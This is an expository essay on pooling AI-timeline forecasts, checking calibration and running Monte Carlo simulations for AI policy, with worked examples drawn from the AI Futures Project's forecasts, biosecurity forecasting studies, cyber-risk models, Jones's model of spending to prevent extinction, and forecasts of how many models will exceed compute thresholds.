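When several forecasters have answered, the planner needs one distribution. The simplest sound method is to take each date in turn and average the probabilities that the event will have happened by then. If F₁ and F₂ are two forecasters' probabilities of arrival by date t, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that add up to one, the pooled probability is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t).

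A tempting shortcut is to average the forecasters' medians, or take the median of them, and perhaps do the same with the other percentiles. Suppose Anna expects a capability soon and Ben expects it much later. The dates below refer to the start of each year. The pooled forecast gives Anna and Ben equal weight, spreads each one's probability evenly between the stated percentiles, and assumes Ben sees almost no chance before 2030.

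| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Ben | 2035 | 2045 | 2065 |
| Average of their percentiles | mid-2031 | mid-2037 | 2050 |
| Pooled distribution | mid-2028 | 2035 | 2060 |

The pooled median is 2035 because Anna gives 90% by then and Ben gives 10%. Averaging their percentiles instead changes the median by only two and a half years, but it shrinks the 80% interval from 31 years to 18. Their dates run from 2028 to 2065, and pooling keeps both views, whereas averaging treats the two as if they had agreed on a compromise.

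A planner who considers being late nine times as bad as being early aims for the 10th percentile. If she averages the forecasters' 10th percentiles, she aims for mid-2031. But Anna puts the chance of arrival by then at 62%, so the forecasters' average probability is over 30%, about three times the risk the planner meant to take.

Taking the median of the forecasters' medians sometimes gives the same result as pooling their full forecasts. For the three August forecasts, both methods give about January 2029 when the pool weights them equally, because the forecasts overlap and Halstead's lies between the others. But the pooled 80% interval runs from early 2027 to around 2050. A ministry that heard only "January 2029" would not learn that one of the three forecasters gave a 10% chance to dates after October 2070.

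Pooling is also known to err in the other direction, giving a forecast that is too uncertain when well-informed people have different information. Suppose two forecasters each start from even odds and reach 80% from entirely separate evidence. Their combined evidence justifies about 94%, but pooling their forecasts still gives 80%. This error is probably small for people forecasting AI, because they mostly read the same benchmarks and company reports.

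The weights should also change as time passes. Anna gave a 50% chance that the event would not happen before 2030, and Ben gave nearly 100%. If it hasn't happened by then, multiplying each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave that outcome, and rescaling, leaves Anna with about a third of the weight and Ben with about two-thirds.

### How wide AI timelines are

In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord collects forecasts to argue that almost everyone's range should be broad. The presidential-term probabilities in the hazard example come from one of these forecasts, Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will match top human experts. His single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. So one of the best-known advocates of short timelines thinks there is a one-in-ten chance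 that such AI is more than about 25 years away.

Ord's own distribution has a similar shape but is broader, with a median of 2038. He is forecasting a different event, the arrival of AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives about a one-in-five chance that this happens within five years. He also cites Epoch AI's summary of leading forecasts from 2023, all of which take at least fifty years to go from 10% to 90% probability.

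Ord's main argument is that well-informed people from different fields have looked at the evidence and reached very different dates, so anyone who gives a narrow range must believe that nearly all of the others are mistaken. This is a good reason for a planner, who usually has no special insight, to use a broad pool. It applies less strongly to a forecaster who has studied one narrow milestone in detail. Kokotajlo's August interval for the automated coder is only a little over three years wide, and that may be reasonable for an event he thinks is close and can track month by month.

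### How far the medians have moved

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts several times, so readers can compare the size of the revisions with the width of the ranges. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, when the scenario appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his most likely year was 2027, while his co-authors had later medians. In December 2025, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The forecast dates then moved earlier during 2026, as the medians for the automated coder show.

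| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Each man's median moved about two years earlier in eight months. This was a large change for Kokotajlo, whose December median is at about the 85th percentile of his August distribution. By August, he thought his old median date was probably too late. Lifland's range is so wide that the same shift made little difference, and his old median is at about the 60th percentile of his new distribution. A plan built on Lifland's whole range would have needed only a small adjustment.

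In November, Lifland and colleagues turned to a later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

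Their main reason was that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Under even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions from August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

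Kokotajlo had become slightly more confident in August because three ways of extrapolating gave similar dates for the automated coder. One used the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, another the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and the third the revenue of the leading AI company. But the team had fitted all three to the same model of AI progress, so a mistake in that model could make all three dates wrong. Agreement between methods justifies a narrower range only if one method can be wrong without the others.

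Other forecasters read METR's report and changed their forecasts less. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. Whether an AI that excels at research would soon surpass experts in every other field depends on things like collecting data in those fields, which METR didn't study. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says many people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier. A planner who replaced her distribution with the AI Futures Project's new one would lose these views, so she should instead add the new forecasts to her pool and remove the same people's old ones.

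### Two forecasts about biology

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts about AI and biology with what happened. People underestimated AI in one study and overestimated it in the other.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI gained various abilities. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

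The median forecast was at least five years too late, but that counts as only one miss. The 68 participants were forecasting the same event with much the same information, so their errors were not independent. The late median also doesn't prove that any one person's range was too narrow, since a participant with a median of 2032 and a 10th percentile of 2025 would have allowed for what happened. The test itself measures how well a model answers questions about experiments, which may differ a lot from how much it helps someone carry them out.

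*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a randomised trial that addressed that practical question. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices minimal instructions and eight weeks in a laboratory to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless type of virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the language models of summer 2025, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results came in, the institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete all three tasks.

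| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five of the 76 novices with the internet alone succeeded, as did four of the 77 with AI models. If the true success rate with the internet alone had been 12%, five successes would not have been surprising, so the 12% forecast may have been reasonable. Four successes out of 77 would be unlikely at any true rate above about 13%, so the 27% forecast was too high by more than chance can explain. Because Active Site assigned the novices at random, the trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not help beginners much with these tasks. It can't show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help.

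In a follow-up survey three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters saw the results and predicted what a 2026 repeat of the trial, at the same size but with newer models, would find. Their median was 7%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. With 77 novices in the AI group, only a result of exactly five successes would fall inside that band, and if the true rate were 7%, this would happen less than one time in five. The band shows how closely the forecasters agreed on a central number, so a planner who mistook it for the range of likely outcomes would be wrong most of the time.

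### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes fall inside her intervals as often as she says they will. Over many questions, her 80% intervals should contain the answer about 80% of the time, with around one outcome in ten below her 10th percentile and one in ten above her 90th.

Checking a forecaster's calibration takes more questions than most people expect. A calibrated forecaster will have two or fewer of five answers fall inside her 80% intervals about 6% of the time, so a poor score on five questions proves little. With twenty questions, she should get about sixteen inside, and she would get twelve or fewer only 3% of the time. Those figures assume that the questions are independent, but twenty questions about AI in the same year are not, because if progress speeds up, most of the answers will miss her intervals on the same side.

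Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. Anyone can get 80% of outcomes inside her intervals by making eight out of ten so wide that they almost always contain the outcome and the other two so narrow that they almost never do. A good score therefore has to reward narrow ranges as well as calibrated ones. Under one standard rule, the penalty for a 90th percentile q and an outcome x is 0.9 × (x − q) if the outcome is above q and 0.1 × (q − x) if it is below. This is the same nine-to-one ratio as in the regulator's loss function, so a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by giving her true 90th percentile. If she puts it at 40 incidents, her penalty is 18 points if 60 happen and 2 points if 20 happen.

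Parry and colleagues scored their forecasters with a rule of this kind on twelve questions that had known answers. The best-scoring fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. The researchers warn that the cut-off was arbitrary and the groups were small.

### Why nobody has scored a forecast of human-level AI

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. By most definitions AGI hasn't arrived yet, so nobody knows which forecasters' intervals will contain the date. When it does arrive, people may not agree that it has. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that existing AI should already count as AGI. Ord, who uses a more demanding definition, accepts that the point is debatable. Even an undisputed date would give each forecaster only one hit or miss, which can't establish that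 her intervals are the right width.

Forecasters can be scored on the intermediate steps they predict. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% with more data. By that measure the scenario was too fast, but not wildly so, and the group now uses the ratio to adjust its forecast dates.

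Most other forecasters expected slower AI progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd’s own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

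The superforecasters came closest in the laboratory trial and did worst on the general pace of AI. This may be because they tend to expect less change than other people do, which helped them when little changed and hurt them when a lot did. A planner therefore can't pick one group as the most reliable and use its median. Pooling superforecasters, AI researchers and company staff is safer, because these groups are known to err in different directions.

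AI systems can now supply some of the forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, at a fraction of the cost of a human team, which would need weeks. A regulator could ask one for percentiles on hundreds of questions. Researchers don't yet know how well these systems do on other kinds of question, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Policy depends on such questions because a planner usually wants to know what would happen if she adopted a rule.

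### Widening a range that has failed

If a forecaster's past intervals have contained too few outcomes, the planner can widen the new ones and use the record to decide by how much. Suppose she has ten old forecasts of quantities such as incident counts or years until a milestone. For each one, she divides the distance from the median to the outcome by the distance from the median to the 10th or 90th percentile, whichever is on the same side as the outcome. She measures both distances on a logarithmic scale, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts the same in either direction. A ratio below one means the outcome was inside the interval.

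If only six of the ten multiples are below one and the eighth smallest is 1.5, intervals one and a half times as wide would have caught eight of the ten outcomes. The planner then applies this to a new forecast with a median four years away and an 80% interval from one year to sixteen. Each end is a factor of four from the median, and four raised to the power of 1.5 is eight, so the widened interval runs from six months to 32 years. With only ten old forecasts, a cautious planner would use the ninth smallest multiple instead of the eighth, because luck affects the results of so few forecasts.

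Where there is no record to measure, forecasters widen their ranges by judgement. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead thought the group's model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland also set his dates later than the model's, to allow for unnoticed mistakes. Both men moved probability towards later dates, but three months later the surprise was in the direction of earlier ones. A planner who wants to allow for unknown errors should move both ends of the interval outward, unless the record shows that the forecaster mostly misses in one direction.

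## Running the range through a policy model

Most policy questions depend on several uncertain quantities. To decide how many investigators to hire, a regulator needs to forecast both the number of incident reports and the work each report will take. Monte Carlo simulation combines such forecasts by drawing a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculating the result, and repeating this thousands of times. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends the method for problems in which many uncertain factors act together, such as the chain of steps in an AI-assisted attack.

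### A simulation from start to finish

The first step is to list the inputs, meaning the quantities that affect the result and that nobody knows exactly. Suppose a large regulator has two: the number of incident reports next year, and the weeks of work that each one takes. If an investigator works 45 weeks a year, the workload in staff-years is

workload = reports × weeks per report / 45.

Each input then needs a distribution. Suppose both are lognormal. The regulator's median is 100 reports with a log-spread of 0.8, so she is 90% sure there will be between 27 and 373. Her median time per report is 1.8 weeks with a log-spread of 0.6, which gives a 90% range of 0.7 to 4.8 weeks.

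She must also decide how far the inputs move together, since a bad year may bring more reports and also harder ones. The computer draws two independent numbers from a standard bell curve, Z₁ and Z₃, and mixes them into a third, Z₂ = ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × Z₃, where ρ is the correlation. It then calculates

reports = 100 × exp(0.8 Z₁) and weeks per report = 1.8 × exp(0.6 Z₂).

If Z₁ is 0.5 and Z₂ is −0.3, there are 149 reports that take 1.5 weeks each, a workload of 5 staff-years.

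The computer then records what each candidate plan would lose in that draw. With the nine-to-one costs used earlier, a team of 4 is one person short and loses about 9 units. A team of 7 has two idle people and loses 2, a team of 14 loses 9, and a team of 19 loses 14. The computer repeats this for every draw and averages the losses for each plan. In a case this simple, a formula gives the averages that a long simulation would approach.

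| Investigators | Average loss if inputs are independent | Average loss if their correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (median workload) | 33 | 50 |
| 7 | 24 | 41 |
| 14 | 19 | 33 |
| 19 | 20 | 31 |

The correlation makes extreme years more common but leaves the median workload at 4 staff-years in both columns, so a regulator who plans on the median would never notice the correlation. The 90th percentile, which is the one to plan for given these costs, rises from about 14 staff-years to 19.

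The regulator also needs enough draws to tell the plans apart. With independent inputs, the loss from a team of 14 varies so much between draws that an average over 1,000 draws is typically off by about 1.7 units, which is more than the difference in average loss between teams of 14 and 19. Using the same draws for every plan makes the comparison much more precise, because a terrible year then raises the loss under all of them. The typical error in the difference is 0.4 units with 1,000 shared draws and 0.13 with 10,000.

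Finally, she should find out which input matters most. One way is to calculate how much learning each input's true value before hiring anyone would reduce her average loss. Her best plan has an average loss of 19 when the inputs are independent. Knowing the number of reports in advance would reduce that to about 10, while knowing the weeks per report would reduce it to about 14. She should therefore spend her research budget on forecasting the number of reports.

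Changing a model's inputs one at a time can miss how they interact. Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, describes a climate model in which greater risk aversion raises the estimated harm from a tonne of carbon if people are reluctant to shift consumption between years, and lowers it if they are willing to. Varying risk aversion alone would show only one of these effects.

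### Simulating AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most detailed public attempt to do this for AI risk is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which has a separate model for each of nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. An attacker has to complete a series of steps to succeed, so experts estimated the chance of completing each step given success at the one before, and the model multiplies these chances to get the chance of success.

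For one of the nine models, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, nine cybersecurity experts estimated each factor for AI systems of increasing skill, as measured by two benchmarks. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. This took so much expert time that the researchers used a language model playing five different experts for the other eight.

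Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's estimates. Someone who expects AI to add many new attackers may also expect it to make each attack more damaging, and drawing the factors from different people would lose that connection. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, keeps the same group of experts for every factor in a model, on the grounds that estimating one factor helps people estimate the others.

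In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected yearly damage. In the model with human experts, the average damage was above the 75th percentile of outcomes, so even a planner who used that percentile would have underestimated the average. No single factor explained most of the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Their models leave out how defenders would respond, so they estimate the harm but don't compare plans for reducing it. A ministry would have to add its own candidate plans and their costs.

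### Why multiplying best guesses goes wrong

Murray and colleagues note that experts asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, and that combining such values across people and factors is statistically unsound. This is a problem for the natural shortcut when there is no simulation, which is to multiply the best guesses for each factor. Medians have much the same problem.

Suppose a disaster happens only if six things all go wrong, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The six are independent of each other. The average chance for each is 50%, so the average chance of disaster is 0.5 multiplied by itself six times, or 1.56%. But the median chance is only 0.07%.

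| Steps with a 90% chance | Probability of this case | Chance of disaster | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 34% | 0.008% or less | 0.1% |
| 3 | 31% | 0.07% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 23% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 5 | 9% | 6% | 35% |
| 6 | 2% | 53% | 53% |

More than half of the average comes from the one case in 64 where all six steps are likely. A single 10% step cuts the product to a ninth of what it would otherwise be, and the other steps can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%.

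Multiplying the medians of the six steps can give an answer that is too high or too low. If each step's probability were equally likely to be 10%, 20% or 90%, the product of the medians would be 0.006%, while the average chance of disaster would be 0.41%, 64 times as high. If the possible values were 10%, 80% and 90%, the product of the medians would be 26%, and the average would be under 5%.

This difference was at the centre of a 2022 dispute. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's essay for a contest about how dangerous AI is, used a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that ends with out-of-control AI permanently disempowering humanity. Bates asked 42 readers of online forums for the probability of each step. With no allowance for uncertainty, their answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, using a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler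 and Toby Ord on why people see no signs of alien civilisations. Each simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each step. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the simulations, and Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%.

One of readers' two main objections to the essay concerned its choice of average. The 1.6% was a geometric mean of odds, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary average of the simulations was 9.65%. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and a precaution that would remove it costs a fifth of the loss. The ordinary average is 25%, so the precaution is worth taking. The geometric mean of odds is about 9%, so someone who used it would skip the precaution and lose more on average, which is why the critics were right about decisions of this kind.

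Bates replied that the whole distribution mattered more than either average. The distribution does matter when a planner can find out more before acting. In the invented six-step case, suppose a precaution costs 1% of the loss and would prevent the disaster entirely. The average risk is 1.56%, so the planner should take it. But if she could first learn which steps were likely, she would take it only when at least five of them were, which happens 11% of the time. Her average cost, including losses from disasters when she skipped the precaution, would fall from 1% of the loss to about 0.3%, so that information would be worth up to 0.7% of the loss. Bates similarly concluded that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low.

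The second objection was that picking each step's answer from a different person assumes that people's answers are unrelated. Suppose Anna thinks all six steps are 90% likely and Ben thinks all six are 10% likely. If the planner trusts them equally, the average of their overall risks is about 27%. Mixing their answers at random lowers it to 1.56%, because nearly all of the mixtures contain at least one of Ben's low numbers. Bates checked the effect on the real survey by multiplying each person's own six answers. The ordinary average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. The choice of average therefore changed the estimate much more than the mixing did. Mixing is still a poor method, because it cuts the average risk almost in half and the better method uses the same data. The cyberattack models avoid the problem because each run uses one expert's answers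 throughout.

### Jones's model of spending to prevent extinction

Median planning is often accused of leading to too little preparation, but a central estimate can also recommend too much. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, asks what share of national income people should spend on making AI less likely to cause human extinction. Jones, an economist at Stanford, models a typical person who gives up a share s of income for T years to reduce a single risk of extinction at the end of that time. The risk that remains is

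δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × exp(−αs),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, and α is how well spending works. Jones sets α from a more intuitive number, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would remove. The formula is α = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

The person should spend until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would if she consumed it. Jones assumes that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, which gives

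φδ₀ × W × (1 − s)² × α exp(−αs) = 1.

Here W is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of consumption. Jones reduces this to about 120, because the risk comes ten years from now, when people will have fewer years left, and because the model gives the future slightly less weight than the present.

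| Input | Central value | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Fraction that spending could remove (φ) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Fraction of that removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Length of the period (T) | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |

With the central values, φδ₀W is about 0.6 and α is 6.9, and the best share is 15.8% of GDP. Jones then drew 10 million sets of inputs, with every value in each range equally likely, and solved the equation for each set. The best share averaged 8.1%, and it was zero in 33% of the draws and at least 1% in 65%. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the published chapter, also concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases it considers.

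The central inputs thus give about twice the average share. One reason is that in a third of the draws the risk is so small, or so hard to reduce, that no spending is worthwhile. Another is that the best share falls if spending works either much worse or much better than in the central case. It is 7.2% if a year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, and 12.5% if it removes four-fifths, because less money is then needed. The best share is a concave function of effectiveness over most of the range, so by Jensen's inequality its average tends to be lower than the best share at average effectiveness.

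The percentages appear to contain an error of units, which makes them unsuitable as budgets. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or roughly $134,000 per American. In the model this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The two figures don't match because Jones counts the protection from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years would divide the left side of the equation by ten, leaving it at only about 0.4 even with no spending, so the best share in the central case would be zero. Some draws would still justify spending, for instance those with a 2% risk that is nearly all removable, so the average share would be higher than the central one.

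Even with this correction, whether spending on AI safety is worthwhile depends heavily on how much the first dollars achieve. On Jones's central curve, spending 1% of one year's GDP (nearly $300 billion in the United States) removes 0.7% of the removable risk. It would need to remove about 1.7% to pay for itself. The early money may well do better than that, since researchers would presumably start with the cheapest and most useful projects.

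### One plan for every draw

Even with the units corrected, the average of the best shares across draws would not be the best share to choose. For each draw, Jones calculates what someone who knows that draw's inputs should spend, but a real planner has to pick one plan before knowing which draw's inputs are right.

For the regulator with ten equally likely incident counts, the best single capacity is 30 if each unit of shortfall is nine times as bad as a unit of excess, and 7 if the two are equally bad. Averaging the best capacity for each count gives 20 in both cases, because it ignores how bad each error is. She should instead average each plan's losses over all ten counts, then compare the plans.

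A calculation made here for illustration, which is not in Jones's paper, applies this to Jones's equation as he wrote it. Suppose only effectiveness is uncertain, with ξ equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.99, and the period is ten years. The planner needs the average of α exp(−αs) over all values of ξ. Writing q for 1 − ξ turns this into the average of −10 ln(q) × q^(10s), which is very nearly 10.1/(1 + 10s)². The best single share then solves

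0.6 × (1 − s)² × 10.1/(1 + 10s)² = 1.

Taking square roots gives 2.46 × (1 − s) = 1 + 10s, so s is about 12%. Using only the central value of ξ gives about 16%, and averaging the best share for each ξ gives about 11%. The average of the best plans happens to be close to the best plan here, but a planner can't count on that.

Climate economists have discussed this problem for years. Their models depend on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and published estimates of it run from below 1°C to over 10°C. Some economists draw a value, find the best carbon policy for it, and average the policies over many draws. Each of those policies suits a planner who already knows the true climate sensitivity and has no reason to insure against being wrong, so the average includes no insurance. Cai warns that this method "may also lead to very biased solutions". Crost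 and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, call it an averaged sensitivity analysis and point out that it resolves all of the uncertainty before the first year begins. Lemoine and Rudik (2017) formally describe its shortcomings and propose choosing each year's policy based on what the planner will know by then.

The same applies to AI, where evidence about the danger arrives while governments are already spending. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, notes that Jones's model has a single decision at the start, whereas decisions about AI and information about its risks unfold together. A better simulation would include plans that change with the evidence, such as spending 1% of GDP now and more if tests reveal a dangerous capability. Analysts can run these plans through the same draws as any other.

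### Errors that more draws don't remove

Ten million draws make the average very precise for the distributions the analyst chose, but those distributions can still be wrong. Jones used a flat range for each input, and such ranges are often arbitrary. His range for extinction risk is 0 to 2%. He calls this conservative and cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. When he raised the upper limit to 10%, the average best share rose from 8.1% to 20.7%, and the fraction of draws with no spending fell from 33% to 13%.

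The shape of the distribution matters as well as its limits. A flat distribution from 0 to 2% has an average of 1%. If the analyst instead spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 2%, so that a risk between 0.01% and 0.1% is as likely as one between 0.1% and 1%, the average is under 0.4%. Either choice could seem neutral, so the analyst should run both and report whether the preferred plan changes.

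Analysts also often assume that inputs are independent because it is convenient. Jones lists a range for each input and no correlations, although a larger extinction risk might be harder to remove. The average removable risk is 0.5% if δ₀ and φ are independent, 0.33% if they move in exactly opposite directions across their ranges, and 0.67% if they move exactly together. An analyst who can't estimate a correlation can at least try both extremes to see how much it matters.

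Cutting off the tail of a distribution tends to make estimates of expected harm too low. In the staffing example with independent inputs, the worst tenth of draws contains 39% of the total workload, so leaving those draws out of the simulation would badly understate the average. The distributions in the cyberattack models have a fixed upper limit, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fatter tail than their method captures. They suggest modelling the tail separately.

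They also found, strangely, that the best AI of late 2025 seemed to reduce the expected damage in two of their models, espionage by top-level states and ransomware against large firms. They attribute this partly to the language model's predictions that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges, which tended to be narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. The distribution they used for quantities such as the number of attackers has an average of (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If the most likely number of attackers is 20 and the range is 10 to 200, the average is 48. If the range shrinks to 10 to 30, the average falls to 20, even though the most likely number hasn't changed.

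Errors in the model itself are the hardest to notice. Jones's model leaves out nine years of cost in all 10 million draws, so the spread of results would not reveal the omission. Comparing the plan's cost with its benefits in a single case does reveal it, and an analyst should do this by hand before running any simulation.

Changing a model's structure can also change the answer more than changing any input does. A follow-up to the *'Dissolving' AI Risk* essay dropped the assumption that events happen in a fixed order, so the problem of controlling AI could be solved before or after a catastrophe. This reduced the estimated risk by about a third. Climate researchers, who also lack a single agreed model, have built many and often average their results. According to *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), giving each model equal weight is known as "model democracy",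 though analysts can also weight the models unequally.

AI policy has few models to average so far. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares scenarios ranging from abundance to human extinction and finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety. Its model differs from Jones's, but it mainly measures how much a society would pay to eliminate the risk. A planner also needs to know how much risk a given sum would remove, and agreement between the two models is not evidence of that. Until someone measures it, she can run the simulation with several very different effectiveness curves and see which plan does tolerably well on all of them.

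## Setting compute thresholds and sizing the regulator

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning used a simulation to forecast the number of models above a compute threshold. Their forecast gives 5th and 95th percentiles as well as medians, so a regulator can compare a plan built on the median with one built on the whole range.

### How the forecast works

The simulation starts from the world's total AI computing power and works down to individual models. Kumar and Manning first estimate how fast that total grows, using two figures. In their data, training compute grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. In a forecast for *AI 2027*, Romeo Dean expects all AI compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, because of more chips, faster chips and a rising share of them doing AI work. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, for a weighted average of about 4.1-fold a year,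 and each run varies that rate at random.

The second step estimates how much of the total compute goes into training models for release, because companies also need compute to answer users' requests and run experiments. Kumar and Manning assume that training takes 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

The third step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of that year's training compute, and those in the next band down, between a tenth and a hundredth of the largest, used about 9%. The simulation keeps roughly this pattern and randomly draws the largest model's share, mostly between 5% and 50%. It then fills each band with models of random size until the band's compute is used up, and counts the models above each threshold. Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times and took the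 percentiles from the results.

You can work out a rough version of one run by hand. Suppose companies use 2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year to train models for release, and the largest model takes 20%, or 4 × 10^26. The top band runs from 4 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 and accounts for 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. A typical model in it uses about 1.3 × 10^26, the geometric mean of the band's two ends, so the band holds about 14 models. The next band has a tenth of the compute and models a tenth of the size, so it also holds about 14, of which about nine are above 10^25. That makes about 23 new models above 10^25 FLOP, about nine of which are above 10^26. Kumar and Manning's median totals for these two thresholds rise by 22 and 7 in 2025.

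The number of models above the threshold depends heavily on the largest model's share of compute. If that share were 10% instead of 20%, the same compute would produce about 37 new models above 10^25 FLOP, because companies would spread it over more and smaller models.

### The range and its record

The table gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the total number of models released by the end of each year.

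| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 51, 77, 119 | 103, 165, 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12, 24, 38 | 45, 81, 148 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0, 2, 5 | 9, 27, 56 |

Kumar and Manning checked the method by running it for 2020 to 2023 at thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. All twelve true counts fell inside the 90% intervals. At 10^24 FLOP in 2023, for example, the interval was 13 to 44 with a median of 22, and the true count was 19.

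This is weaker evidence than it looks. In four of the twelve cases no model came near the threshold, so the simulation only had to predict zero. The counts are running totals, so a good result in one year makes a good result in the next more likely. Kumar and Manning also fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years they tested it on. The check shows that the method can reproduce the recent past, but it gives little evidence about whether the 90% interval for 2028 has a 90% chance of containing the actual count.

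The forecast depends heavily on its assumptions. When Kumar and Manning drew the largest model's share from a flat distribution, the 2028 median for 10^25 FLOP fell from 165 to 137. Their data, collected by the research group Epoch AI, also leave out many smaller models because they include only "notable" ones, such as those that are widely cited, widely used or expensive to train. When Kumar and Manning shifted compute towards smaller models as a possible correction, the median rose to 359, with a 95th percentile of 637. One reasonable version of the model therefore has a median above the 95th percentile of another.

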